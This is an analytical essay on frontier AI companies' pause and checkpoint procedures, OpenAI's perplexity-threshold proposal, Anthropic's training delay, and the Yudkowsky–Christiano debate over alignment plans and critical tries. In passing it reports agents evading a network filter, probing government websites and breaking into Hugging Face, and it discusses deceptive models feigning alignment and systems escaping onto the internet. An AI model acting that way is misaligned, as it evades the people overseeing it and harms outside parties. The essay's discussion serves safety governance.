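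But every company can make this argument. If each will stop only when it is well ahead, companies that are level with each other will all continue, even if they would all prefer to stop. The condition for pausing would also rarely hold, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei himself wrote in November 2026. Anthropic already knew about competition. It had held back its first Claude in 2022, as TIME recounts, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. A commitment to pause that couldn't survive competition therefore lacked the fifth part from the beginning.

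### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's corresponding document, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

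On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Eleven days later, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. By its own account in *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later, it began giving selected organisations access to Astra, but reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

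The framework requires safeguards at the "Critical" level, not a permanent halt, so a release two days after that label did not break the rule. OpenAI also acted when it merely could not rule out the danger, which is the right way to handle an unclear result. The weakness is that OpenAI itself ran the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them good enough, while standing to gain from the release.

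The stops later in September had little to do with a threshold. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that it did so because an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

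OpenAI gave something up in making these decisions, and they count in its favour. But people made them after something had gone wrong or colleagues had objected, and outsiders could not have predicted them from a published rule. A company that relies on judgment to decide when to stop may well stop at the right times, but outsiders can't tell beforehand whether it will, and afterwards they have no standard for saying it should have stopped sooner.

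In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed that companies should need a safety case before frontier training runs could continue. This would move the usual checkpoint from release to training, which makes sense after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during an internal test of a model, with no release involved. It would also require a company to stop if it lacked good evidence of safety, whereas a rule to stop only if a test finds danger lets a company with a bad test carry on. In the example, a test that caught only 40% of dangerous systems would let more of them through under the usual rule, but it would make a poor safety case because the company would have to defend the detection rate.

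The difficulty is deciding when a safety case is good enough. The best alignment safety case so far still lacks some of the evidence it needs, so a strict reviewer would stop frontier training for a long time, while a lenient one would accept an argument with known gaps. The proposal needs a reviewer outside the company and a written standard set before the training run begins.

### Perplexity as a threshold

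By November, OpenAI had moved to a proposal for the whole industry, with perplexity as its main measure. Pachocki made the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, developers take a text that it did not see in training and note the probability pᵢ that it gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln pᵢ over the whole text:

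log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI has tracked this number for years. If its figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to the following typical (geometric average) probabilities for the right token:

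| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. OpenAI expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but Free Press Journal reports that the company doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

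This ignorance is the best argument for the measure. A test for bioweapons skills can only find bioweapons skills, whereas a limit on perplexity would make developers stop and look around even if the next dangerous ability is one that nobody has thought of. Perplexity also covers improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. An employee of METR, speaking personally, made this point in a comment quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. (The name belongs to the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI.)

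The same blog post includes a graph from OpenAI that shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Perplexity reflects pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, but most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training that taught models to reason. A checkpoint based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

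Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test material. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection about comparisons. OpenAI's test material comes from its internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), which adds that Pachocki's post lists several of the measure's weaknesses. An outside body could make scores easier to compare by testing all models on the same secret text and scoring them per character instead of per token. A model trained on more code would still score better on code, regardless of its other abilities.

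Perplexity is therefore a reasonable trigger for a closer look, provided other measurements can trigger one too. It is not evidence that a system is safe, and OpenAI doesn't use it that way. Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

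OpenAI restated the proposal as company policy on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The statement calls for evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. It would also require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

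The proposal has only two of the five parts, a candidate for the measurement and the outline of an action. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times, citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. But the proposal addresses the problem that caused Anthropic's pledge to fail. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and gives its own September pause as an example of what a company gives up by being cautious. A threshold that applied to every company would remove the argument that stopping only lets a careless competitor take the lead.

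### Anthropic delays a training run

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company did this because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for these models than it had at the time. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

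Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety, security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thought that readers who saw only a delay were underrating the package, because moving researchers away from capabilities work is expensive too.

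Anthropic accepted this delay nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause, and without waiting for its competitors. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race this close. So the weaker rule did not prevent a significant delay, just as OpenAI's stops in September did not require a threshold.

But the delay includes an action and lacks most of the other parts of a procedure. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has not said what progress would be enough. The 14-day wait depends more on the calendar than on evidence. It gives people time to find a problem, but it works as a checkpoint only if finding one extends the wait.

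Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it alone decides when the work is finished. The essay says Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing. The author admits that this makes the delay more believable, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The filing doesn't help anyone judge whether security and alignment are better in January than they were in November.

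Outside evaluators could help with that. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this an excellent commitment but says that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because they are protecting their intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory tests and audits will matter unless somebody explains what follows from a bad result.

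Amodei's proposals for legislation would supply some of that. The November essay calls for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes an earlier form of the idea, in which the developer of a model that reached a defined threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before continuing or deploying it. If a government agency or a licensed tester decided whether the evidence was good enough, and companies could not change the threshold, the procedure would be much stronger than any a company has adopted. Whoever wrote the procedure would still have to choose the thresholds and safety properties.

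### Knowing when to stop without knowing how to succeed

A company could follow an excellent checkpoint procedure for years and be no closer to an aligned AGI, because the procedure specifies when to stop but not how to solve alignment.

This objection is strong because a company that doesn't know how to pass a checkpoint has a good reason to move it. A week's pause to run a test is easy to defend to investors or staff, but an indefinite pause is very hard to defend when rivals continue and nobody can describe what would end it. Anthropic gave up its pledge before it ever had to defend such a pause. A checkpoint procedure therefore lasts longer when it comes with a research strategy. Amodei seems to accept this. NDTV Profit reports that he thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time, and that he would spend it on better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study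 of what happens inside a model) and testing.

Some critics draw the opposite conclusion and want development to stop, with no next step specified. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why the company would notice that AI was unsafe to build. A checkpoint procedure should make Amodei's promise more definite by naming the results that would convince Anthropic to stop.

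A good procedure still makes it less dangerous to act without a blueprint. In the example, the test cut the share of dangerous systems in use from 20% to 5%, even though nobody had learned how to make any system safer. This is a large gain, because people are already building AI systems before they understand them.

How large a risk is acceptable depends on what happens when a dangerous system gets through. With the original test, a company that puts ten systems into use one after another has about a 42% chance of using at least one dangerous one, if the risks are independent. That may be tolerable if the company can notice the failure, switch the system off and improve the test, but otherwise even a 5% risk from one system is far too high.

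A procedure with checkpoints should require stronger evidence at each successive threshold. A decent test result might be enough for a system that could do only limited damage. But if nobody could undo a system's failure, the procedure should require an argument that the system will behave well in situations no test has covered, which a blueprint would also have to contain.

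## Is the demand for an alignment plan a category error?

Critics complain that nobody has a plan for aligning AGI. A natural reply is that alignment is a research problem, and that demanding a plan before anyone has found the solution is like asking explorers for a map of the country they are about to explore. If this is right, the critics have misunderstood the problem, and researchers don't need to apologise for having no plan.

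The philosopher Gilbert Ryle named this kind of confusion a *category mistake* in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and museums, and then asks where the university is. The visitor takes the university for one more building, when it is the way everything he has seen is organised. In another example, someone watches a cricket match, learns what the bowlers and batsmen do, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit, a question that, like the visitor's, can't be answered by looking harder.

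A request can also be unreasonable without being a category mistake. In 1900, it would have been unreasonable to demand an immediate proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers, because nobody could have produced one. But a proof is the right kind of thing to ask for, and Andrew Wiles published one in 1995. Asking how much the theorem weighs is a category mistake because theorems don't have weight. A simple test is whether any discovery could satisfy the request.

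Equivocation, by contrast, is a fault in an argument. Suppose a journalist learns that the health ministry has no vaccine formula, and writes: "The ministry has no plan. A ministry with no plan has no idea how the epidemic will end. So this ministry has no idea how the epidemic will end." The first two sentences may both be true if "plan" means a blueprint in the first and a theory of victory in the second. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the ministry may have a good account of how quarantine will end the epidemic.

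### The charge, premise by premise

Written out in full, the charge against people who demand an alignment plan is:

1. Alignment is an unsolved research problem.
2. Nobody can write a blueprint for solving a problem that is still unsolved.
3. People who demand an alignment plan are demanding a blueprint.
4. It is a mistake to demand something that nobody can yet produce.
5. So the demand for an alignment plan is a mistake.

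Few people in the field would dispute the first premise. "We have not solved alignment," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune in a 2026 interview, according to Mint, adding that he believed no other company had either. He said he gets nervous when he hears rumours that people think they have solved it well enough to keep training because their model is "a nice guy".

Mint also reports Altman's view that alignment isn't a problem people can solve once and then set aside, because the work has to continue as AI becomes more capable. That doesn't make asking for a blueprint a category mistake, because a blueprint for one AI system would still be a blueprint even if the next system needed a different one. Flu viruses keep changing, for example, so manufacturers regularly need a new vaccine formula, but each formula is still a blueprint for that season's vaccine.

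The second premise is true of a finished blueprint, but people can write a draft and mark the gaps, as Buhl and colleagues did in their safety case.

The fourth premise is too strong, because whether it is true depends on who is being asked for a plan. As in the footbridge example, the conclusion holds for researchers but fails for a company about to operate a system nobody could stop, even if the third premise is true.

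The conclusion also doesn't make the demand for an alignment blueprint a category mistake. A textbook from the future could satisfy that demand, so by the simple test, the demand is at worst premature.

Another version of the charge is closer to Ryle's example. Suppose a critic tours an AI company, meets the interpretability team, the security staff and the people who deliberately build deceptive models, and then asks where the plan is. The company might answer that the plan is the way all this work is organised, and that the critic is like Ryle's visitor, who expected the university to be one more building. This is a good answer if the company has a research strategy. But a town can have libraries, museums and playing fields without having a university. If nobody can explain how the projects fit together, the company has no plan, and the critic made no category error in asking for one.

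### What Yudkowsky's words ask for

The third premise is about what people mean when they ask for a plan. The best-known case is items 42 and 43 of *AGI Ruin*.

In item 42, Yudkowsky writes that surviving worlds have "a plan for how to survive". People could survive without aligning any AGI, for instance if governments agreed never to build one and kept to the agreement, so this sounds like a theory of victory. He outlines one with two steps in item 6. Somebody has to align an AI system well enough for it to carry out a "pivotal act", and that act has to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example, which he calls a mild overestimate of what is needed, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI.

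He also writes that surviving worlds had their plan several decades before 2022, which means the 1990s at the latest. Researchers did not invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, until 2017. Yudkowsky himself mentions that the field used a bad network component for decades before people discovered and popularised a much simpler and better one. Nobody in the 1990s could have drawn up a detailed design using parts that did not exist. A surviving world might have built its AI in some other way, but it would still have needed a theory of victory or a research strategy before it had a design.

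The complaint about "giant visible gaping holes" could apply to any kind of plan, so a critic could equivocate about what counts as a hole. A blueprint with no method for making the system honest certainly has one. But a theory of victory can include finding such a method as a step without describing it, so a critic who counts the missing method as a hole is judging the theory as a blueprint. By that standard, every survival plan fails until somebody has solved alignment.

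Paul Christiano thinks Yudkowsky does something similar with research projects. In his June 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that Yudkowsky often objects to one version of a project, such as a particular way of using interpretability tools in training, and becomes pessimistic about the whole approach. But the approach succeeds if future researchers find even one version that works, so a critic has to consider the best existing version and ask whether its flaws are likely to remain hard to fix as people learn more. A commenter on the post said Yudkowsky was equivocating between saying that an approach "doesn't obviously solve" the problem and saying that it is doomed.

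Yudkowsky comes closest to demanding blueprints in item 43, where he writes that people in surviving worlds answer each newly suggested danger with "solution plans" or a reason why it shouldn't arise. Even there, "solution plans" could mean either worked-out solutions or plans for finding them.

The same item ends with a complaint about people who shrug and say that they will have to wait for experimental evidence. This is an attack on a research strategy, and it is fair if they can't name the experiment, its date or what they would do about a bad result. Yudkowsky makes a deeper objection in item 13, where he argues that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence won't appear naturally in weaker systems. Researchers could try to produce these problems early, on purpose, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still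 work on a superintelligence, which he thinks sounds hard.

Christiano is more hopeful about one of the most important cases, an AI system that pretends to be aligned, because he thinks researchers can study it in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die, but if they succeed, they can study the problems that the pretence would have hidden. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about what researchers can learn from experiments, and would still disagree if they agreed on a definition of "plan".

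### Can one demand include all of this?

Yudkowsky uses "plan" for several things, but he may not be equivocating. The phrases could describe parts of one large document.

Suppose the health ministry's main document explains how the epidemic will end. Someone points out that the vaccine will spoil in villages without electricity. Officials could answer with solar-powered refrigerators, or with evidence that the vaccine survives a month of heat. If they have neither, they could start a six-week trial of a more stable version and decide what to do if it fails. They attach each answer to the main document, and they also look for more problems themselves.

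On this reading, Yudkowsky wants a theory of victory that addresses every known lethal problem. Decades before AGI, it would describe research on most of these problems, and solutions would replace those descriptions as AGI came closer. The preamble to *AGI Ruin* suggests that by the end he wants "justifiable cause to believe" that an AGI powerful enough to be useful will not kill everyone. That requires the kind of argument found in a blueprint, but only by the time someone operates the system.

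This demand is consistent, and it makes the third premise false, because most of what it requires is not a blueprint. It is still a lot to ask. The reading is also generous, since Yudkowsky never says that a good research programme would be an acceptable answer to a lethal problem. If only finished solutions count, he was asking in 2022 for something nobody could have written, and the charge that he asked too early would be right.

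### How researchers replied in 2022

Christiano rejects item 42 in his twenty-sixth disagreement. He doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, and he doubts that Yudkowsky has an accurate picture of what successful real-world plans look like. He gives no examples of such plans there, and says at the start that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them.

But in the eighteenth of his agreements, he concedes that if the alignment problem proves severe and emerges quickly, people would be much better off with a clearer plan made further in advance. He describes the current approach as roughly "we'll learn a lot about it and iteratively improve" if alignment turns out to be a real problem. He writes that no plan for aligning AI has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of iteration and modification, so people would still have to adapt a clearer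 plan, but they could start from something that looked like it might work on paper.

The two views are compatible because Yudkowsky treats the lack of a plan as evidence about which kind of world we live in. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all worlds like ours survive, and that 90% of the survivors and 20% of the others have a plan by this stage. The lack of a plan is then terrible news, because it lowers a world's chance of surviving from 50% to 10 ÷ (10 + 80), or about 11%.

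Now suppose only 10% of the survivors and 5% of the others have a plan. A world with a plan has a 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, chance of surviving. A world without one has a 90 ÷ (90 + 95), or 49%, chance, barely below the 50% we started with. Worlds with plans are more likely to survive, which is consistent with Christiano's agreement, but lacking a plan is almost no evidence about survival, which is consistent with his disagreement. Nobody knows the real percentages, because nobody has seen another civilisation face this problem.

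In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team anonymously gave their own opinions in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Item 42 was one of the four they disagreed with most. According to the summary, the kind of plan they imagine Yudkowsky has in mind "does not seem necessary for a world to survive". One member was unsure because it wasn't clear whether somebody would build a dangerous AGI no matter what.

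Another member gave the sharpest reply, which was that, depending on what "plan" means, either there is a plan or many surviving worlds don't have one. In a loose sense, DeepMind and other companies had plans in 2022, so Yudkowsky was wrong to say that there wasn't one. In a strict sense, there was no plan, but many worlds survive without one. Yudkowsky needs a single sense in which surviving worlds have a plan and ours doesn't. The large document with attachments might provide it, since nobody had written one in 2022 and arguably most surviving worlds would have.

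The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Its organisers shortened item 42 to the claim that surviving worlds probably have a plan by this point, leaving out the requirements that the plan be written, public and decades old. Some members rated only these short versions. The short version of item 43 is that too few people have noticed or understood the risks. It doesn't mention plans, so the team's division over it isn't useful evidence here. The members also stress that they don't speak for DeepMind as a whole.

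In the comments on Christiano's reply, one reader asked what the plan was, if there was one. The reader guessed that Christiano saw the same holes as Yudkowsky but had ideas for fixing them, and said a written, public plan would be reassuring. Another commenter thought the real dispute was about how detailed something must be to count as a plan. If "keep doing alignment research until the problem is solved" counts, then whether it has a hole depends on how hard alignment is. The commenter cited the Wright brothers, who succeeded without Yudkowsky's kind of plan.

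The fullest answer to the reader was that there was no plan with an acceptably high chance of working that would survive scrutiny under mildly pessimistic assumptions. Even in the best worlds, which would have many very good plans and a lot of analysis of how each might go, people wouldn't follow any existing plan very closely if alignment turned out to be hard. The reader had also suggested that the plan was at least to fix the holes before deploying a powerful AGI. The reply was that there wasn't really a plan to do that either, though many people hoped for it and some had thought about how to delay deployment by six months to two years if things looked risky. So by 2022, both sides could see that a checkpoint procedure was missing, although Yudkowsky doesn't specifically ask for one in his two items.

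The 2026 reappraisal of Yudkowsky's list mostly sides with Christiano. It argues that Christiano's predictions about AI have held up better, for example that developers would train systems on many short tasks and then use them alongside people in larger projects. A commenter thought the two men's records were closer than that. The reappraisal also complains that Yudkowsky's arguments rely heavily on undefined words such as "powerful" and "dangerous". The same complaint applies to "plan". Christiano's forecasting record gives us some reason to trust his picture of how AI will develop, but very little reason to trust either man's claims about what surviving worlds write down.

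### How much of a plan can be missing?

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people's plans are normally partial. Someone might decide in March to visit Boston in June but leave the choice between train and plane until later, because they can't foresee everything and have other things to think about. The unfinished plan is still useful, since it gives them a reason to keep those days free and start looking at fares.

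A partial plan also has to be consistent with the traveller's beliefs and other plans, and the traveller has to fill in the details in time. Not having a ticket is fine in March but a serious problem on the evening before the trip, even though the plan is as detailed as it was in March.

So how much detail makes something a plan may depend on how much people need to have filled in by now. Suppose one part of an alignment method takes eight years to develop. If AGI is fifteen years away, researchers can leave that part blank for another seven years, but if AGI is five years away, they should have started three years ago. Two people can therefore agree about every gap in a plan and still disagree about whether the plan is any good, because they expect AGI at different times. When nobody knows the date, it is prudent to start early on the parts that take longest.

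A company's plans also need to be consistent with each other. A company may plan to spend years learning how to align a system and also plan to release a much stronger one every few months. Each plan could make sense alone, but the company can't carry out both if the research has to come first.

The computer scientist Martha Pollack drew another distinction in her work on programs that infer what people are trying to do. In one sense, a plan is a recipe for achieving something, which a person can know without intending to use it. In the other sense, having a plan is a state of mind in which a person intends to take certain actions and believes that they will achieve the goal. Pollack needed the distinction because people's plans often rest on mistakes. Someone who asks for a hospital's telephone number to talk to a friend has a plan even if the friend has already gone home, and a helpful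 program has to notice the mistake.

Yudkowsky complains about the lack of plans in both senses. He wants a written document, which is a recipe. But he also writes that key people in surviving worlds take "internal and real responsibility" for finding the flaws in their own plans, which is a state of mind. A company could have the recipe without the state of mind. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment programme had a fairly good recipe, but the company reportedly never delivered the computing power it had promised.

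Calling the demand a category error doesn't address this part of the complaint, because a company can be serious about the plans it has even if it's impossible to write an alignment blueprint today. Outsiders can look for evidence of that seriousness by checking whether the company has provided the staff and money its plan requires.

### Answering with a list of projects

Developers can make the opposite mistake by describing a research agenda when someone asks how the arrival of AGI could end well. Suppose a journalist asks a health ministry how an epidemic will end, and the ministry replies that it is funding three laboratories. Even if the reply is true and the laboratories are excellent, the journalist still doesn't know how the epidemic will end.

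Report cards can make this harder to notice. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed nine companies, five of which responded. The evidence covered 37 indicators. Each of the seven reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator under a heading, and the institute averaged their grades.

The existential safety heading has four indicators: the company's strategy, its internal monitoring and control, its technical safety research and its support for outside research. A company with excellent research but no account of how the danger would end could get the same grade as one with a good account and little research. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, but we can't tell from that grade which kind of plan they lack.

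The reviewers also mix the kinds. They describe several constructive attempts at existential safety as "entirely inadequate", including Anthropic's constitutional classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), OpenAI's call for new governance institutions, and Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring. A filter is a safeguard, a governance institution might be part of a theory of victory, and monitoring belongs in a checkpoint procedure. A filter could be very good at stopping people from getting help with weapons and still add almost nothing to an account of how the existential danger passes.

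Another of their comments, "detection is not prevention", is more useful. Interpretability and monitoring of a model's written reasoning may reveal that the model is misaligned, but the company then has to do something about it. A company whose strategy consists only of these methods has a research agenda rather than a plan.

David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor and one of the reviewers, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", according to the Future of Life Institute. He doesn't specify in that remark what would make a plan credible. The index's recommendations to individual companies are easier to act on. Google DeepMind should settle who can stop a deployment without its executives' agreement, which is currently unclear. OpenAI should end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic should replace its qualitative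 thresholds with numbers. Each recommendation identifies a missing part of a checkpoint procedure. The leaders of Mistral, a French company, consistently play down the risk instead of offering any strategy.

The previous edition covered eight companies. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced it for the institute and welcomed five leading companies answering the survey for the first time. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D on existential risk, and quoted the index's finding that the companies lacked "credible long-term risk-management strategies". Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with the worst grades. The best grade has since risen from a D to a D+, but the seven reviewers each chose their own weights, so such a small change may not mean anything.

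Altman's interview shows how a developer can talk about all four kinds of plan without completing any. By his own account, there is no blueprint. Continued work on the values that AI should follow is an agenda. He said that a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and would not. This resembles the threshold in a checkpoint procedure, but Mint's account of the interview includes no way of measuring the risk. He also said he would be happy to tell investors that the company had to act against their financial interest for the good of humanity, but the account gives no trigger for such action.

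He came closest to a theory of victory when asked about bringing the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google together to discuss common safety measures. "I think that will happen," he said. He also described an attractive outcome, in which AI eventually contributes to cures for all diseases. But Mint notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has opposed calls for a slowdown, so an account of how to reach that outcome would have to explain why Zuckerberg would agree to measures that slowed Meta down.

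It would be unfair to expect a complete theory of victory in a magazine interview, but a journalist could ask Altman to describe a world in which the danger has passed. He could answer even if, as he believes, nobody can solve alignment once and set it aside. Cities always have to guard against fire, but building codes, inspectors and fire brigades keep most fires from destroying a whole city. If alignment is like that, the end state is a permanent arrangement that keeps the risk very low, and Altman could say who would run it, who would pay for it and how it would keep up with more capable systems.

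## Does having only one chance make a blueprint necessary?

Most inventors don't have a blueprint when they start. They build something, watch it fail and change it. Someone who wants to defend Yudkowsky's demand can accept this and argue that alignment is an exception:

1. People can usually do without a detailed plan because they can try again after a failure.
2. Nobody can try again after a failed critical try.
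3. So the design has to be right before the critical try.
4. So people need a blueprint.

Suppose each design that a team tries has an independent 20% chance of working, and a failure wastes only time and money. In ten attempts, the team has an 89% chance of finding at least one design that works. If the first failure ends everything, the team's chance is only 20%. To have an 89% chance on its first attempt, the team would have to know beforehand most of what it would have learned from the failures.

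Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to having only one chance. In item 3 of *AGI Ruin*, he writes that if people could go back four years whenever an AGI destroyed everything, they would work out within a century which ideas succeed. A critical try can also happen without a deliberate launch, for example if a system breaks onto the internet and builds something smarter than itself on hacked machines, or if it can manipulate the people it talks to. Nobody will give developers a list of the parts that have to be right the first time. Item 4 adds a deadline, because other developers will soon be able to build the same thing. He thinks that either limit alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, and that people face both at once.

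The third step is reasonable if it means that people need good reason beforehand to expect the design to work. But the fourth step doesn't follow from it. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith 2024) gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker won't learn from the mistake, so the sip is a kind of critical try. Yet people don't ask for the bottle's blueprint first, because the chance of poison is tiny.

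Having only one chance therefore means that people need more confidence, but they can get it from a blueprint or from long experience with similar cases. To reach the fourth step, the argument also needs the premise that experience with weaker AI systems can't provide enough confidence.

### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano's first disagreement with Yudkowsky is about that premise. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that people have to get alignment right on the critical try, but he thinks they can learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. He says Yudkowsky often equivocates between having to succeed on the critical try and being unable to learn anything before it. Christiano expects a lot of useful feedback, since researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, interpretability standards they can't yet meet, and theoretical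 questions they can't yet answer.

He worries more that nothing forces developers to use this feedback. An engineer whose bridges fall down soon runs out of customers, but an AI company can probably sell valuable products without solving alignment. He concludes that having one chance makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less. He also concedes that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions, because feedback on them will come too late.

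The charge of equivocation is only partly fair to the 2022 list, since item 3 says that people can gather all sorts of information from less powerful systems. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Commenters argued over whether Christiano had misread him. One said Yudkowsky had always asked whether people would learn enough, and that replacing "enough" with "anything" was a straw man. Another thought the list mostly kept the claims separate, but that Yudkowsky often seemed to move towards saying people could learn little.

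The essay at least makes clear which claim he now defends, and he illustrates it with space probes. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, after decades of experience with other probes, and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the long weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test parts in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness, and what they had learned from earlier missions didn't prevent the loss.

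His other example is the Viking 1 lander, whose mistakes engineers could correct after launch by sending new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could never receive another correction. A commenter objected that more care on the ground would have prevented this. That seems right, so Viking is a better example of Christiano's institutional problem than of a danger that only the real attempt could reveal.

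Researchers can learn a lot about a system and still be far from learning enough. Suppose a system has ten possible flaws, any of which would be fatal, and researchers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one beforehand. On average they fix nine of the ten, but the chance that they fix all ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To have a 90% chance of fixing them all, they need about a 99% chance of fixing each one.

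Yudkowsky expects AI researchers to fall short of this for several reasons. They have to train a system in settings where it can't do fatal harm if it is misaligned, and the training has to keep working in settings where it can. The system may also face new temptations, because it has a real opportunity to overpower its developers only once it is strong enough to do so. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity for a weaker system and train it to refuse, but he expects that training to fail in a much more intelligent one. He also thinks something like Soares's sharp left turn is likely, in which many safeguards fail at about the same time. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to leave descendants for tens of thousands of years before they invented contraception.

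Christiano gives the familiar reply that AI ability rises gradually, so developers don't need to make the whole advance at once. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He would expect people bred for friendliness to stay friendly across the current range of human behaviour, although they might not stay friendly far beyond it.

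So both men think that lessons from one system carry over to similar systems but may fail for very different ones. They disagree about how different the first critical system will be from the last safe one. Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open, and one is what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. We can't answer that question by studying past technologies, but we can learn how people have prepared for a first use that had to work, and when they had a blueprint.

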